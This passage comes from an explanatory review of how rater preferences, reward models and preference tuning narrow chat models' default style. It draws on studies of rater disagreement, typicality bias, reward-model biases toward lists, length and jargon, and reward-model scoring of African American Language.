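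To test whether this mattered for training, they rebuilt the PRISM data with different sets of candidate answers and had GPT-4o always choose the answer closer to one target value. When the candidates were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, training hardly moved a model towards the target. With negatively correlated candidates from one model, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. So even a rater who always favours the same value can have almost no influence when the candidates are too alike. GPT-4o both made the training choices and judged the results, so these win rates don't measure what people would prefer.

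The team used the method to collect Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. But Movva and colleagues found that its answers differ mostly in topic and values, and fairly little in style. The model that wrote them was instructed to give answers reflecting diverse values, and it did. PRISM has more variety in style, tone and refusals. Researchers could just as easily instruct a model to write a summary, a first-hand account, an appeal and an argument from precedent, but neither dataset was collected that way.

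### Disagreement about style and about content

Raters can disagree about layout even within a fairly uniform style. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. Raters differed more on this than on any other feature the researchers found.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines more generally why people who see the same two answers choose differently. In its two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, several raters judged each pair. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories.

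| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
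| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, inventions or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Style accounts for much of the disagreement in both datasets. Disagreements about content are spread across the other classes. For example, one rater may notice a factual error that another misses, or two answers may interpret a vague request differently.

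Style and content are harder to separate than the table suggests. Raters disagreed on whether a 356-word list of considerations or a 53-word reply was the better answer to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The taxonomy classifies this as a difference in length, but the longer answer also contains more advice. Complexity is also hard to separate from content, because simplifying an explanation usually means leaving something out.

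The taxonomy has no category for choosing between testimony and summary, or between an individual's word and an institution's. It would be hard to apply if one rater preferred the factory summary because it mentioned studies and another preferred the resident's account because the resident was there. The categories came from pairs that raters had seen, and those pairs may rarely have offered such a choice. The taxonomy also doesn't compare countries, so it can't show whether people in India and the United States disagree about different things.

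### Story morals in 14 languages

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked readers in many countries to choose between human and model writing. They machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, into all 14 languages. People in those countries wrote 588 morals for the stories. Several models also wrote morals, after being told to answer as a native speaker from each country.

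Readers in each language then saw a story summary and picked the better of two morals. The researchers varied whether a moral was written for that story or another one, and whether its writer came from the reader's own country and language group. Across more than 2,100 choices, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition. Among the human morals, they strongly preferred those written for the right story and slightly preferred those from their own culture.

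This counts against the idea that readers outside the English-speaking world would find a model's default manner alien. It is less clear what they liked about it. Wu and Piper suggest fluency and polish, or the generality of the morals. The models' morals also expressed values more explicitly. For a Korean story, human morals included "Fate always finds you", while GPT-4o wrote "Self-sacrifice can bring great love." When GPT-4o labelled the morals using a list of ten basic human values, it assigned none to 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the models'. Gemini left far fewer morals without a value, but the human ones still lacked one more often.

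The human-written morals were not especially strong competition. Their writers were online workers summing up a machine-translated plot summary, and the researchers replaced about 12% of the morals for resembling a model's too closely, which may have removed some of the more polished ones. Readers also chose only between general statements, never between a moral and a story.

The morals that models wrote for stories varied less across languages than those people wrote. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in its morals in 12 of the 14 languages. Training a model on these readers' choices would favor the more uniform morals, even though the readers slightly preferred morals from their own culture.

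### Experiments that vary tone, evidence or source

Few experiments vary tone, directness, narrative or type of source across countries while holding the content fixed. None of the studies described here does so for whole forms of argument, and the closest ones each cover only part of the question.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o in their own languages. One version of the chatbot used colloquialisms and emojis, had a human name and varied its response time, while another was neutral and machine-like. The researchers separately varied whether the chatbot was warm and empathetic or factual and focused on the task. They measured trust by how many of 100 points participants entrusted to the chatbot in a game with real incentives.

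Overall, people trusted the informal, warm version and the neutral, factual one almost equally, and the researchers could rule out a difference larger than a fifth of a standard deviation. Trust seemed to differ between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike versions, and Japanese participants reported less trust in the version that was informal but not warm. These comparisons were exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country. Content also varied, because participants chose their topics and the more humanlike chatbots wrote more. The conversations were about everyday subjects such as food, so they provide little evidence of whose claims people would believe about a factory.

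*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) found that raters' native language affected their judgments and that raters marked responses down for small grammatical errors. But the study had only 57 participants, who were judging whether a model had made harmful answers safer.

Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest test of how a source affects credibility in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries obscure, meaningless statements attributed at random to a scientist or a spiritual guru, so participants had little to judge by except the source. Participants rated the scientist's statements 0.70 points more credible than the guru's on a seven-point scale. The gap varied between countries, with a standard deviation of 0.16, but the scientist was rated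 more credible in all 24. The gap varied far more between individuals within a country than between countries.

So trust in scientific authority is not limited to Western raters, and a reward model that gives some credit to scientific sources may reflect a very common preference. But the experiment compared scientific authority with that of a guru talking nonsense, so it is weak evidence of how raters would judge a resident who has watched a factory for nineteen years.

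*Cultural differences in the persuasiveness of normatively strong and normatively weak expert evidence* reports earlier experiments in which expert evidence persuaded both Dutch and French readers more than anecdotes did. For Dutch readers, statistics were more persuasive than expert evidence, which was about as persuasive as causal explanations. For French readers, expert evidence was as persuasive as statistics and more persuasive than causal explanations. Because these experiments compared kinds of evidence, the content changed along with the form.

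### From values to forms of argument

Surveys of values can't by themselves show which arguments people will trust, because values and forms of argument can vary separately. Traditional values don't necessarily lead people to trust elders and proverbs, nor secular values to trust statistics. So the survey of 15,000 people, in which the models' English answers covered only 41% of participants' scores, doesn't show that the models' forms of argument suit only a minority of people.

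Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. One possible answer begins "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength" and another "Remember that healing takes time". The values differ, but both answers are brief reassurances with no story, source or proverb. Choosing the first shows a preference for religious comfort, but not whether the person prefers answers that use testimony. People's values don't determine how they argue, since a theologian can defend traditional values in numbered, impersonal propositions and a secular campaigner can build a whole case on one family's experience.

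Predictions based on broad cultural groupings have also been poor. In *Cultural differences in the persuasiveness of evidence types and evidence quality*, Hornikx and Hoeken (2007) report that the psychologist Richard Nisbett expected Western cultures not to differ in reasoning and persuasion, because they share a Greek inheritance. In their two experiments, with 600 people each, the French and the Dutch differed in which types of evidence persuaded them and in whether better evidence persuaded them more. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mention the theory that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects make people more open to humanlike machines, but their Japanese participants reacted badly to some humanlike features.

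Values still have some predictive power. Hoogeveen and colleagues found that the scientist's 0.70-point advantage shrank by about 0.21 points for each standard deviation increase in religiosity, mostly because people who were more religious found the guru more credible. If that trend were linear, the advantage would disappear only for people more than three standard deviations above average in religiosity.

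## How a majority taste becomes a model's default style

Raters in the same country can disagree about which answer is best, yet a chat model trained on their choices usually answers in one recognisable style. This is partly because a reward model merges everyone's choices into a single score, and training the chat model to raise that score can make it follow a moderate preference almost every time.

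### From a 70/30 preference to a near-certain answer

Training against a reward model balances the average score of the answers against the distance the chat model has moved from its starting point. Write p_old for an answer's probability under the starting model and p_new for its probability after training. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r − b × average of ln(p_new / p_old)

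Both averages are over the answers the new model writes. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and b sets how heavily the developer penalises this divergence.

To find the best balance, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from answer B to answer A. For each unit moved, the average score rises by r_A − r_B, and the penalty rises by b times the difference between ln(p_new / p_old) for A and for B. At the optimum no such move brings a net gain, so the rise in score equals the rise in penalty for every pair of answers. Rearranging gives

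p_new(A) / p_new(B) = [p_old(A) / p_old(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B) / b)

The new probability of any answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r / b). Skobelev, Fithian and Han note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) that DPO fits a model of the same form.

If 70 of 100 raters prefer the encyclopedic summary about the factory to the resident's account, the gap between the scores is 0.85. The table shows how often a model that writes only these two answers would then choose the summary.

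| Share of summaries before tuning | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 38% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and b = 1, tuning reproduces the raters' split. Halving b squares the factor by which tuning multiplies the odds, and lowering b from 1 to 0.1 raises that factor to the tenth power. At b = 0.1, the resident's account would appear about once in 4,800 answers, although 30 in 100 raters preferred it. Juzek and Ward measured a 52.4% preference for overused words, and even that slight preference would shift a 50/50 split to about 72/28 at the same b.

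The starting model matters most when the penalty is heavy. At b = 0.5, a model that initially wrote summaries only 10% of the time would still mostly tell the resident's story after tuning. And because the formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, tuning can't introduce a style whose starting probability was zero.

These figures describe the optimum, which real training runs usually don't reach, but tuned models can still be about this lopsided. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when the target was an even spread over several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. The paper attributes this to instruction-following training, which normally includes supervised fine-tuning, so preference tuning may not be the cause.

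### Pooled raters and the Borda count

The score gap may not match the preferences of any group of raters. Suppose 70% of raters choose the summary over the resident's account nine times in ten, and the other 30% choose it two times in ten. The pooled rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Separate reward models for the two groups would learn gaps of 2.20 and −1.39, while a shared one would learn a gap of 0.80. If the chat model starts out equally likely to write either text and b = 0.1, it would end up writing the summary more than 99.9% of the time for everyone, including the people who would choose it two times in ten.

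Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out the general effect of such pooling. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or interpretation of the word "helpful". They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

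The Borda winner is the majority's choice when there are only two answers, but with three it can be an answer that most people would not pick first. For example, the summary wins if 60 raters in 100 rank the resident's account first, the summary second and the campaigner's appeal last, while the other 40 rank the summary first, the appeal second and the resident's account last.

| Answer | Against the summary | Against the account | Against the appeal | Average |
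|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Resident's account | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Campaigner's appeal | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

The summary gets the highest score even though 60% of the raters prefer the resident's account. An institutional style could therefore become the default because nearly everyone finds it acceptable, even if it isn't the majority's favourite. The result also depends on which answers raters see. Without the appeal, the resident's account would win 60/40. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who prefer the resident's account falsely ranked the summary last, the summary's average would fall to 40% and the account would win.

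Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a lower score. The few students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. They prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it collects.

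Pooling does less harm when disagreement resembles random noise of the same size for every answer, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Ignoring the intensity of preferences can even be a protection, since a system that favored whoever felt most strongly would have its own dangers. The proof also assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to appear, and real preference data meets neither condition.

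But hidden context does affect real reward models. In one half of Anthropic's early preference data, raters picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, and the one trained on the harmlessness half did so for 3.7%. Training on both halves produced a compromise that neither group of raters had asked for, with the harmful answer scoring higher for 25.1% of the prompts.

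### Typicality bias

Raters need not admire institutional prose for tuning to narrow a model's style. They may only like what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to older findings in psychology, such as that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily read text as truer. They write the score of an answer as

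r = r_true + a × ln(p_base) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, p_base is its probability under a base model, and a measures how strongly raters favour predictable text. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. If the base model is also the starting point for tuning, putting this score into the optimum gives

p_new is proportional to p_base^(1 + a/b) × exp(r_true / b)

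Any positive a makes the exponent larger than 1, which exaggerates the base model's existing tendencies. Suppose two styles are equally useful and the base model uses them 60/40. If a equals b, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 69/31. If a is five times b, the split becomes 92/8.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated a from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, and the researchers tested whether the more predictable one was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 when they measured predictability with Llama 3.1's base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5's, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

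These estimates can't go directly into the exponent because they use average predictability per token (a word or part of a word), while the exponent applies to whole answers. The paper's odds ratios avoid this problem. On the Llama measure, an answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had about 1.42 times the odds of winning, so it won about 59% of the time. If the factory summary had that advantage over an equally correct resident's account, the gap would be 0.35. An even split would become 67/33 at b = 0.5 and 97/3 at b = 0.1.

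Even when two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may also be clearer or more complete, and raters would be right to reward that. In the paper's checks on four other datasets, raters preferred the more predictable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These checks are weaker because they didn't match answers for correctness, and in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 did the rating.

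It is also unclear whether the most predictable answer is an institutional one. If a base model would most likely continue the factory question with a neighbour's reply, typicality bias favours that reply. It favours the encyclopedic summary only if a summary is already the starting model's most likely continuation, which supervised fine-tuning on impersonal example answers could easily cause.

The narrowing mostly affects what a model writes by default, and other styles are still available to someone who knows how to ask. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked tuned models for several answers with the probability of each, the models' poems, stories and jokes were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when they asked for a single answer.

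### Length, lists, jargon and confidence

Several features of institutional style have earned rewards regardless of content. Early evidence came from *OffsetBias* (2024), in which Park, Jwa and colleagues collected cases where model judges such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 chose a wrong answer over a right one, and looked for what the wrong answers had in common. One cause was length, which began to mislead a judge they had trained once the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one. Judges also gave more credit to answers that cited authorities, gave figures or used technical terms, a bias the researchers called concreteness. The resident's account of the factory is concrete as well, with its nineteen years and quiet Sundays, but it has no citations or technical terms. These judges are now obsolete, and the researchers selected or wrote the 80 test cases to trigger the biases.

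*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test. The researchers rewrote answers to increase one feature while holding the rest as constant as they could, then compared the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges with people's choices. The models chose the more structured version, usually a list, 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time.

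People also liked lists, and the reward models seem to have learned this preference from the raters in their training data. When only one of two answers in that data had a structured layout, raters picked it 65.5% of the time. On layout, the reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time.

Jargon was different. The raters behind the training data picked the more technical answer 54.4% of the time. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated jargon from other differences, people liked it less than that figure would suggest, but the reward models strongly favoured it and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Jargon may have accompanied something that raters valued in the original data, such as expertise, and the reward models may have learned to reward the jargon instead. Across all five features in the study, the features' correlation with choices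 was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. A reward model can therefore exaggerate or even reverse a taste before the chat model's training amplifies it further.

The reward models also tended to favour vague answers that touched on many points over answers that made a few specific claims. This preference may be compatible with the concreteness bias from 2024, since a list of broad claims and a paragraph full of citations can both look thorough. The people in most of these comparisons lived in the US or the UK, and all the questions were in English, so the gap between people and reward models could be different in other countries or languages.

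Newer judges have different tastes. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute, but they weighted the attributes differently. Gemma 3, for example, weighted empathy above correctness, while Gemma 4 weighted following instructions above correctness. The reference ratings also varied, and the wordier answer tended to be preferred in one dataset and rejected in another.

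Raters' tastes also differ between sources of data. Movva and colleagues found that raters in Anthropic's data, like PRISM's, marked down jokes and informality. A developer who trained on Reddit votes instead could end up with a different default style.

There is less direct evidence about confidence. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Zhou and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models are reluctant to express uncertainty, but this doesn't show that raters rewarded confidence. InstructGPT, by contrast, hedged on easy questions, and PRISM raters gave lower ratings to both definite opinions and refusals to give one. A style can state facts firmly and stay neutral about what to conclude from them, as encyclopedias do, but none of these studies tested that combination.

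### Tastes that come from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference data, so some of the reward model's preferences come from what that language model had already learned rather than from raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

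Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In one earlier case, the same developer trained both versions on the same preference data, and the Llama version still ranked "Freedom" highest while the Gemma version ranked "Love" highest. The base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, before any instruction or preference training.

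The researchers then trained their own reward models on the same data with the same settings. The difference shrank during training, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. With reward models built on a third family, Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000.

These are one-word answers about values, and preferring the word "freedom" doesn't imply preferring impersonal prose. Christian and colleagues write that preference tuning handles style and tone effectively, while values persist. Their experiments show that two reward models trained on the same raters' preferences can still disagree. Testing whether they also disagree about testimony or advocacy would take a similar experiment with whole answers.

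What a base model learns depends partly on what developers remove from its training text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters that developers have used to screen web text before pretraining, along with three systems that screen chatbots' inputs and outputs. Some of the filters are lists of forbidden words. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. Two linguistics students read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged.

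The audit concerns who a sentence mentions and doesn't compare first-person accounts with reports, so it is only indirectly relevant to rhetorical norms. If filters remove much of what a community writes about itself, that kind of writing will be less predictable to a base model, and any bias towards predictable text will then put such writing at a disadvantage. Nobody has measured this whole process. The 88.5% figure also needs some caution, because there were only two readers and the researchers chose the sample to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

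### Predictable writers and predictable judges

A model that has learned to write predictably might also reward predictable writing when it acts as a judge, and so pass the habit on through AI feedback. Some evidence suggests that finished models do reward it. In a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, model judges gave higher scores than people did to text that the models could easily predict.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training to see whether writing and judging changed together. At each stage, the model wrote short stories for ten prompts and picked one story from each of 200 pairs written by the other family. The writing became more predictable. Measured by the other family's base model, stories from OLMo-2's trained versions were 7 to 9% less surprising per token than those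 from its base version. For Zephyr, the drop was 24 to 25%.

Training hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. When asked which story was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one never grew by as much as one percentage point over the base model's, though the data don't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Training instead made their choices depend more on the order in which the stories appeared and, in most of the tests, on their length. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, while Zephyr's did not. Any preference a judge has for predictable text may therefore come from pretraining rather than from raters. The experiment used models with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and short stories, which are very different from arguments about a factory.

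This taste for predictability is hard to isolate. In a follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce stories that were less predictable but equally good, and could not do so reliably. Some of the unpredictable stories contradicted themselves, and in six of eight pairs the two researchers, reading blind, preferred the predictable one. The typicality estimate from HelpSteer has the same problem, since raters who chose the more predictable answer may have been choosing the one that made more sense.

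In both families, almost all of the change in the outside measure of predictability happened during supervised fine-tuning, and DPO slightly reversed it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu on other models, in which supervised fine-tuning instead preserved variety and DPO reduced it. The paper also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Those stories explain the habit without a general theory of raters' taste.

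Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model less varied either. Skobelev and colleagues trained four chat models to imitate people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, two answers from the same model to the same question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two respondents' answers did, for three of the four models. After enough examples, all four came close to the human rate. Those examples came from thousands of people who disagreed with one another, whereas most example answers in a recipe such as Tülu 3 came from other chat models.

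## How reward models score African American Language and other dialects

Dialect is the easiest to isolate of the four ways in which answers about the factory can differ. A researcher can rewrite an answer in another dialect without changing its facts, source or order, and check whether a reward model's score changes. The main tests of this kind use African American Language (AAL), and their results depend heavily on who or what did the rewriting.

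### Benchmark answers converted by rule

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a standard test set. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model passes if it gives the better answer the higher score. The researchers removed items containing computer code, which left 1,843, and ran every prompt and answer through two sets of ten rules. One set changes grammar, turning "What is identity theft?" into "What identity theft?" The other changes spelling to suggest pronunciation, turning "with" into "wiff".

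All 17 models were less accurate on the converted items. The drops ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points and averaged 4. Twelve of the drops were statistically significant.

The researchers then compared each answer's score with the score of its converted version. They measured the difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. All 17 models scored the standard English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03, with an average of 0.68.

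The reward models scored standard English answers higher than AAL answers even when the prompt was in AAL, by an average of 0.57, compared with 0.62 when the prompt was in standard English. These scores would not encourage a chat model to reply to AAL prompts in the same dialect.

Mire and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops partly because preference data contains too little AAL. They scored the public datasets behind the reward models with a classifier, built from tweets and neighbourhood census data, that estimates how closely a text resembles AAL. The datasets averaged between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for a collection of AAL written or spoken by people.

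### Pairs written by people

That collection also allowed a second comparison of scores. It contains 2,365 AAL texts, mostly tweets, each with a standard English version written by a person. The results were very different.

| | Converted benchmark | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Standard English | AAL |
| Source of the other version | Rules | People |
| Prompt | Yes | None |
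| Models scoring standard English higher | 17 | 6 |
| Models scoring AAL higher | 0 | 9 |
| No significant difference | 0 | 2 |
| Range of d (positive favours standard English) | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

The three models that favoured AAL most strongly were all trained with direct preference optimisation. Researchers score a text with such a model by measuring how much training raised or lowered the text's probability. This score is a sum over tokens, so it depends partly on the text's length. Among the 12 ordinary reward models, five favoured standard English, five favoured AAL and two showed no significant difference.

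Mire and colleagues also checked whether scores were lower for texts that the classifier rated as more like AAL. On the human-written texts, scores fell as the AAL rating rose for nine models and increased for eight. This test doesn't hold content constant, so it is weaker evidence about dialect than the matched pairs are.

The researchers give more weight to the converted benchmark because the human-written pairs are unlike what reward models normally judge. Most are social media posts, and because no prompts were available, the models had to score them as replies to an empty message. These weaknesses are real, but the converted benchmark also has a serious one, since its AAL was generated by automatic conversion rather than written by people.

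Rewriting may also make a text slightly less natural, which would count against AAL in the benchmark and against standard English in the human-written pairs. The models' actual preference could therefore lie between the two results. A fairer test would have AAL speakers write answers to ordinary chatbot prompts in both dialects, and Mire and colleagues call for a similar dataset.

### What conversion rules get wrong

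Three AAL speakers had judged the output of each grammar rule acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. Linguistics students who speak AAL had rated the respelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

These checks are weaker than they may seem. If each change has a 91.4% chance of being acceptable and errors are independent, an answer with ten changes has about a 41% chance of containing no errors. A sentence can also be grammatical without being something anyone would write. Dialect speakers judged whether the output of Multi-VALUE, a related converter, was grammatical. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends the tool but warns that it is imperfect. According to *DialectLLM* (2026), rule-based conversion misses the context in which people use dialect features and often exaggerates those features.

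In examples that Mire and colleagues print, the conversion failed badly, turning "each other" into "eat otha", "make" into "mac", and "could" into "coot". A low score for such text may be a penalty for bad spelling. Because the researchers applied the grammar and respelling rules together, their results can't show how much of the penalty was for AAL grammar.

Converting answers to AAL can also damage one answer in a pair more than the other. In one item, the right answer to "Divide 45 by 9" became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." The rules left the wrong answer, "22.5", unchanged, and the reward model chose it. Another model preferred the bare reply "1234" to a long, garbled refusal to reveal someone's iPhone PIN. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is, but such damage could lower accuracy even in a reward model with no bias against AAL.

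### Scores for questions asked in AAL

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,200 reasoning problems. Each problem had a standard English and an AAL version, with exactly the same correct answer. A positive gap means the answer scored higher after the standard English question.

Eight of the ten models had a statistically significant gap. Five gave higher scores after standard English questions and three after AAL questions. Two reward models built by the same developer on the same size of Llama had gaps with opposite signs. The gap was +0.41 for the one built on the base version and −0.19 for the one built on the instruction-tuned version.

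The direction also depended on the task.

| Task | Average gap | Higher scores after |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.43 | Standard English |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | Neither, since the gap was not significant |
| Logic | −0.08 | AAL |
| Planning | −0.14 | AAL |

All of these effects were small, with d no larger than 0.25. Yang reports that every model favoured standard English on some tasks and AAL on others.

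Yang then scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, using Christian and colleagues' method for comparing reward models' values. Fragments found only in the AAL texts scored higher than those found only in the standard English texts in nine of the ten models, with an average d of −0.24. Fragments from Chicano and Singaporean English had a larger advantage. So the reward models do not simply penalise words associated with AAL. But the two lists also differ in meaning. The dialect fragments included "lil" and "wanna", and the standard ones included "Calculate" and "regardless", which are strange answers to the question in any dialect.

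These results cast doubt on the claim that reward models consistently score AAL lower across models and topics. They don't overturn the earlier finding about answers, because Yang changed the dialect of the question. Yang's gap compares scores across two questions, while raters compare only answers to the same question. Part of the gap may therefore be a constant that the reward model adds to the score of every answer to one of the questions, which would cancel out in every comparison raters made.

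Such a constant would also cancel when a developer trains a chat model on the scores, so a reward model could give every answer to an AAL question half a point less without pushing the chat model towards worse answers. To test whether AAL speakers would get worse answers, a researcher could score the same right and wrong answers to both versions of the question and check whether the right answer outscores the wrong one by less in the AAL version.

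Neither study trained a chat model on the scores. All 27 reward models are publicly downloadable, and those behind the leading commercial systems are not available for this kind of test. Yang notes that closed systems may amplify or reduce the disparities.

### Dialect gaps before preference tuning

Some differences between dialects exist before raters are involved. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that AAL makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. When Yang gave nine base models the reasoning problems in both dialects, all nine assigned lower probabilities to the AAL versions. The average gap was 0.56 on a natural-log scale, which means a typical token was about 1.75 times less probable in AAL. Typicality bias would therefore disadvantage AAL even if nobody disliked the dialect.

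*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that standard English continuations were more predictable than AAL ones for all six models, even when the preceding text was in AAL. The results varied more when the models were asked to choose a continuation. After AAL text, Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, Gemma 3 chose AAL 63.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 chose the two about equally often.

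In the word-guessing game that Ryan and colleagues used, the gap in accuracy between American, Indian and Nigerian English grew from about 1 point in the base models to as much as 17.1 points after all later training, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Some gap in understanding remains in newer chat models. Yang gave the reasoning problems to eight of them, and all were less accurate in AAL. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.0% in AAL, and the other models lost between 1.5 and 5.7 points. Like the guessing game, these problems test only understanding.

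Supervised fine-tuning also seems to matter most when developers want a model to write in dialect. *DiaLLM* (2026) reports that dialect features were almost absent from its models' output until supervised fine-tuning on dialect text, and that later preference-style training only changed how often they appeared. A method that directly rewarded the models for using features from a catalogue of English dialects earned the highest reward but produced the fewest dialect features on an independent measure. Adding points for dialect to a reward model's score may therefore not be enough to make a chat model write convincingly in dialect.

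A reward model's preferences also do not always carry over to the chat model. The Starling reward model's ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' views in a 2017 Gallup poll, but the chat model trained on its scores ranked countries much as its base model had. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the preference-tuning prompts rarely asked for opinions about countries, so the reward model's preferences had few opportunities to affect the chat model.

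Dialect could follow the same pattern. If a chat model almost never writes in AAL, the reward model has few AAL answers to penalise, so even a strong bias against AAL would have little effect. For the same reason, a reward model that scored AAL highly would not be able to encourage it.

Llama 2's answers to survey questions did shift during training, however. The base version's answers matched those of Nigerian respondents 2.5 points more than those of Americans, while the chat version's matched those of Americans 3.5 points more. The version saved after supervised fine-tuning is not public, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

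### Judgments about the speaker

A model can also judge a writer by their dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear speech in two dialects and judge the speakers. They put a tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives, then repeated this with a standard English translation of the tweet.

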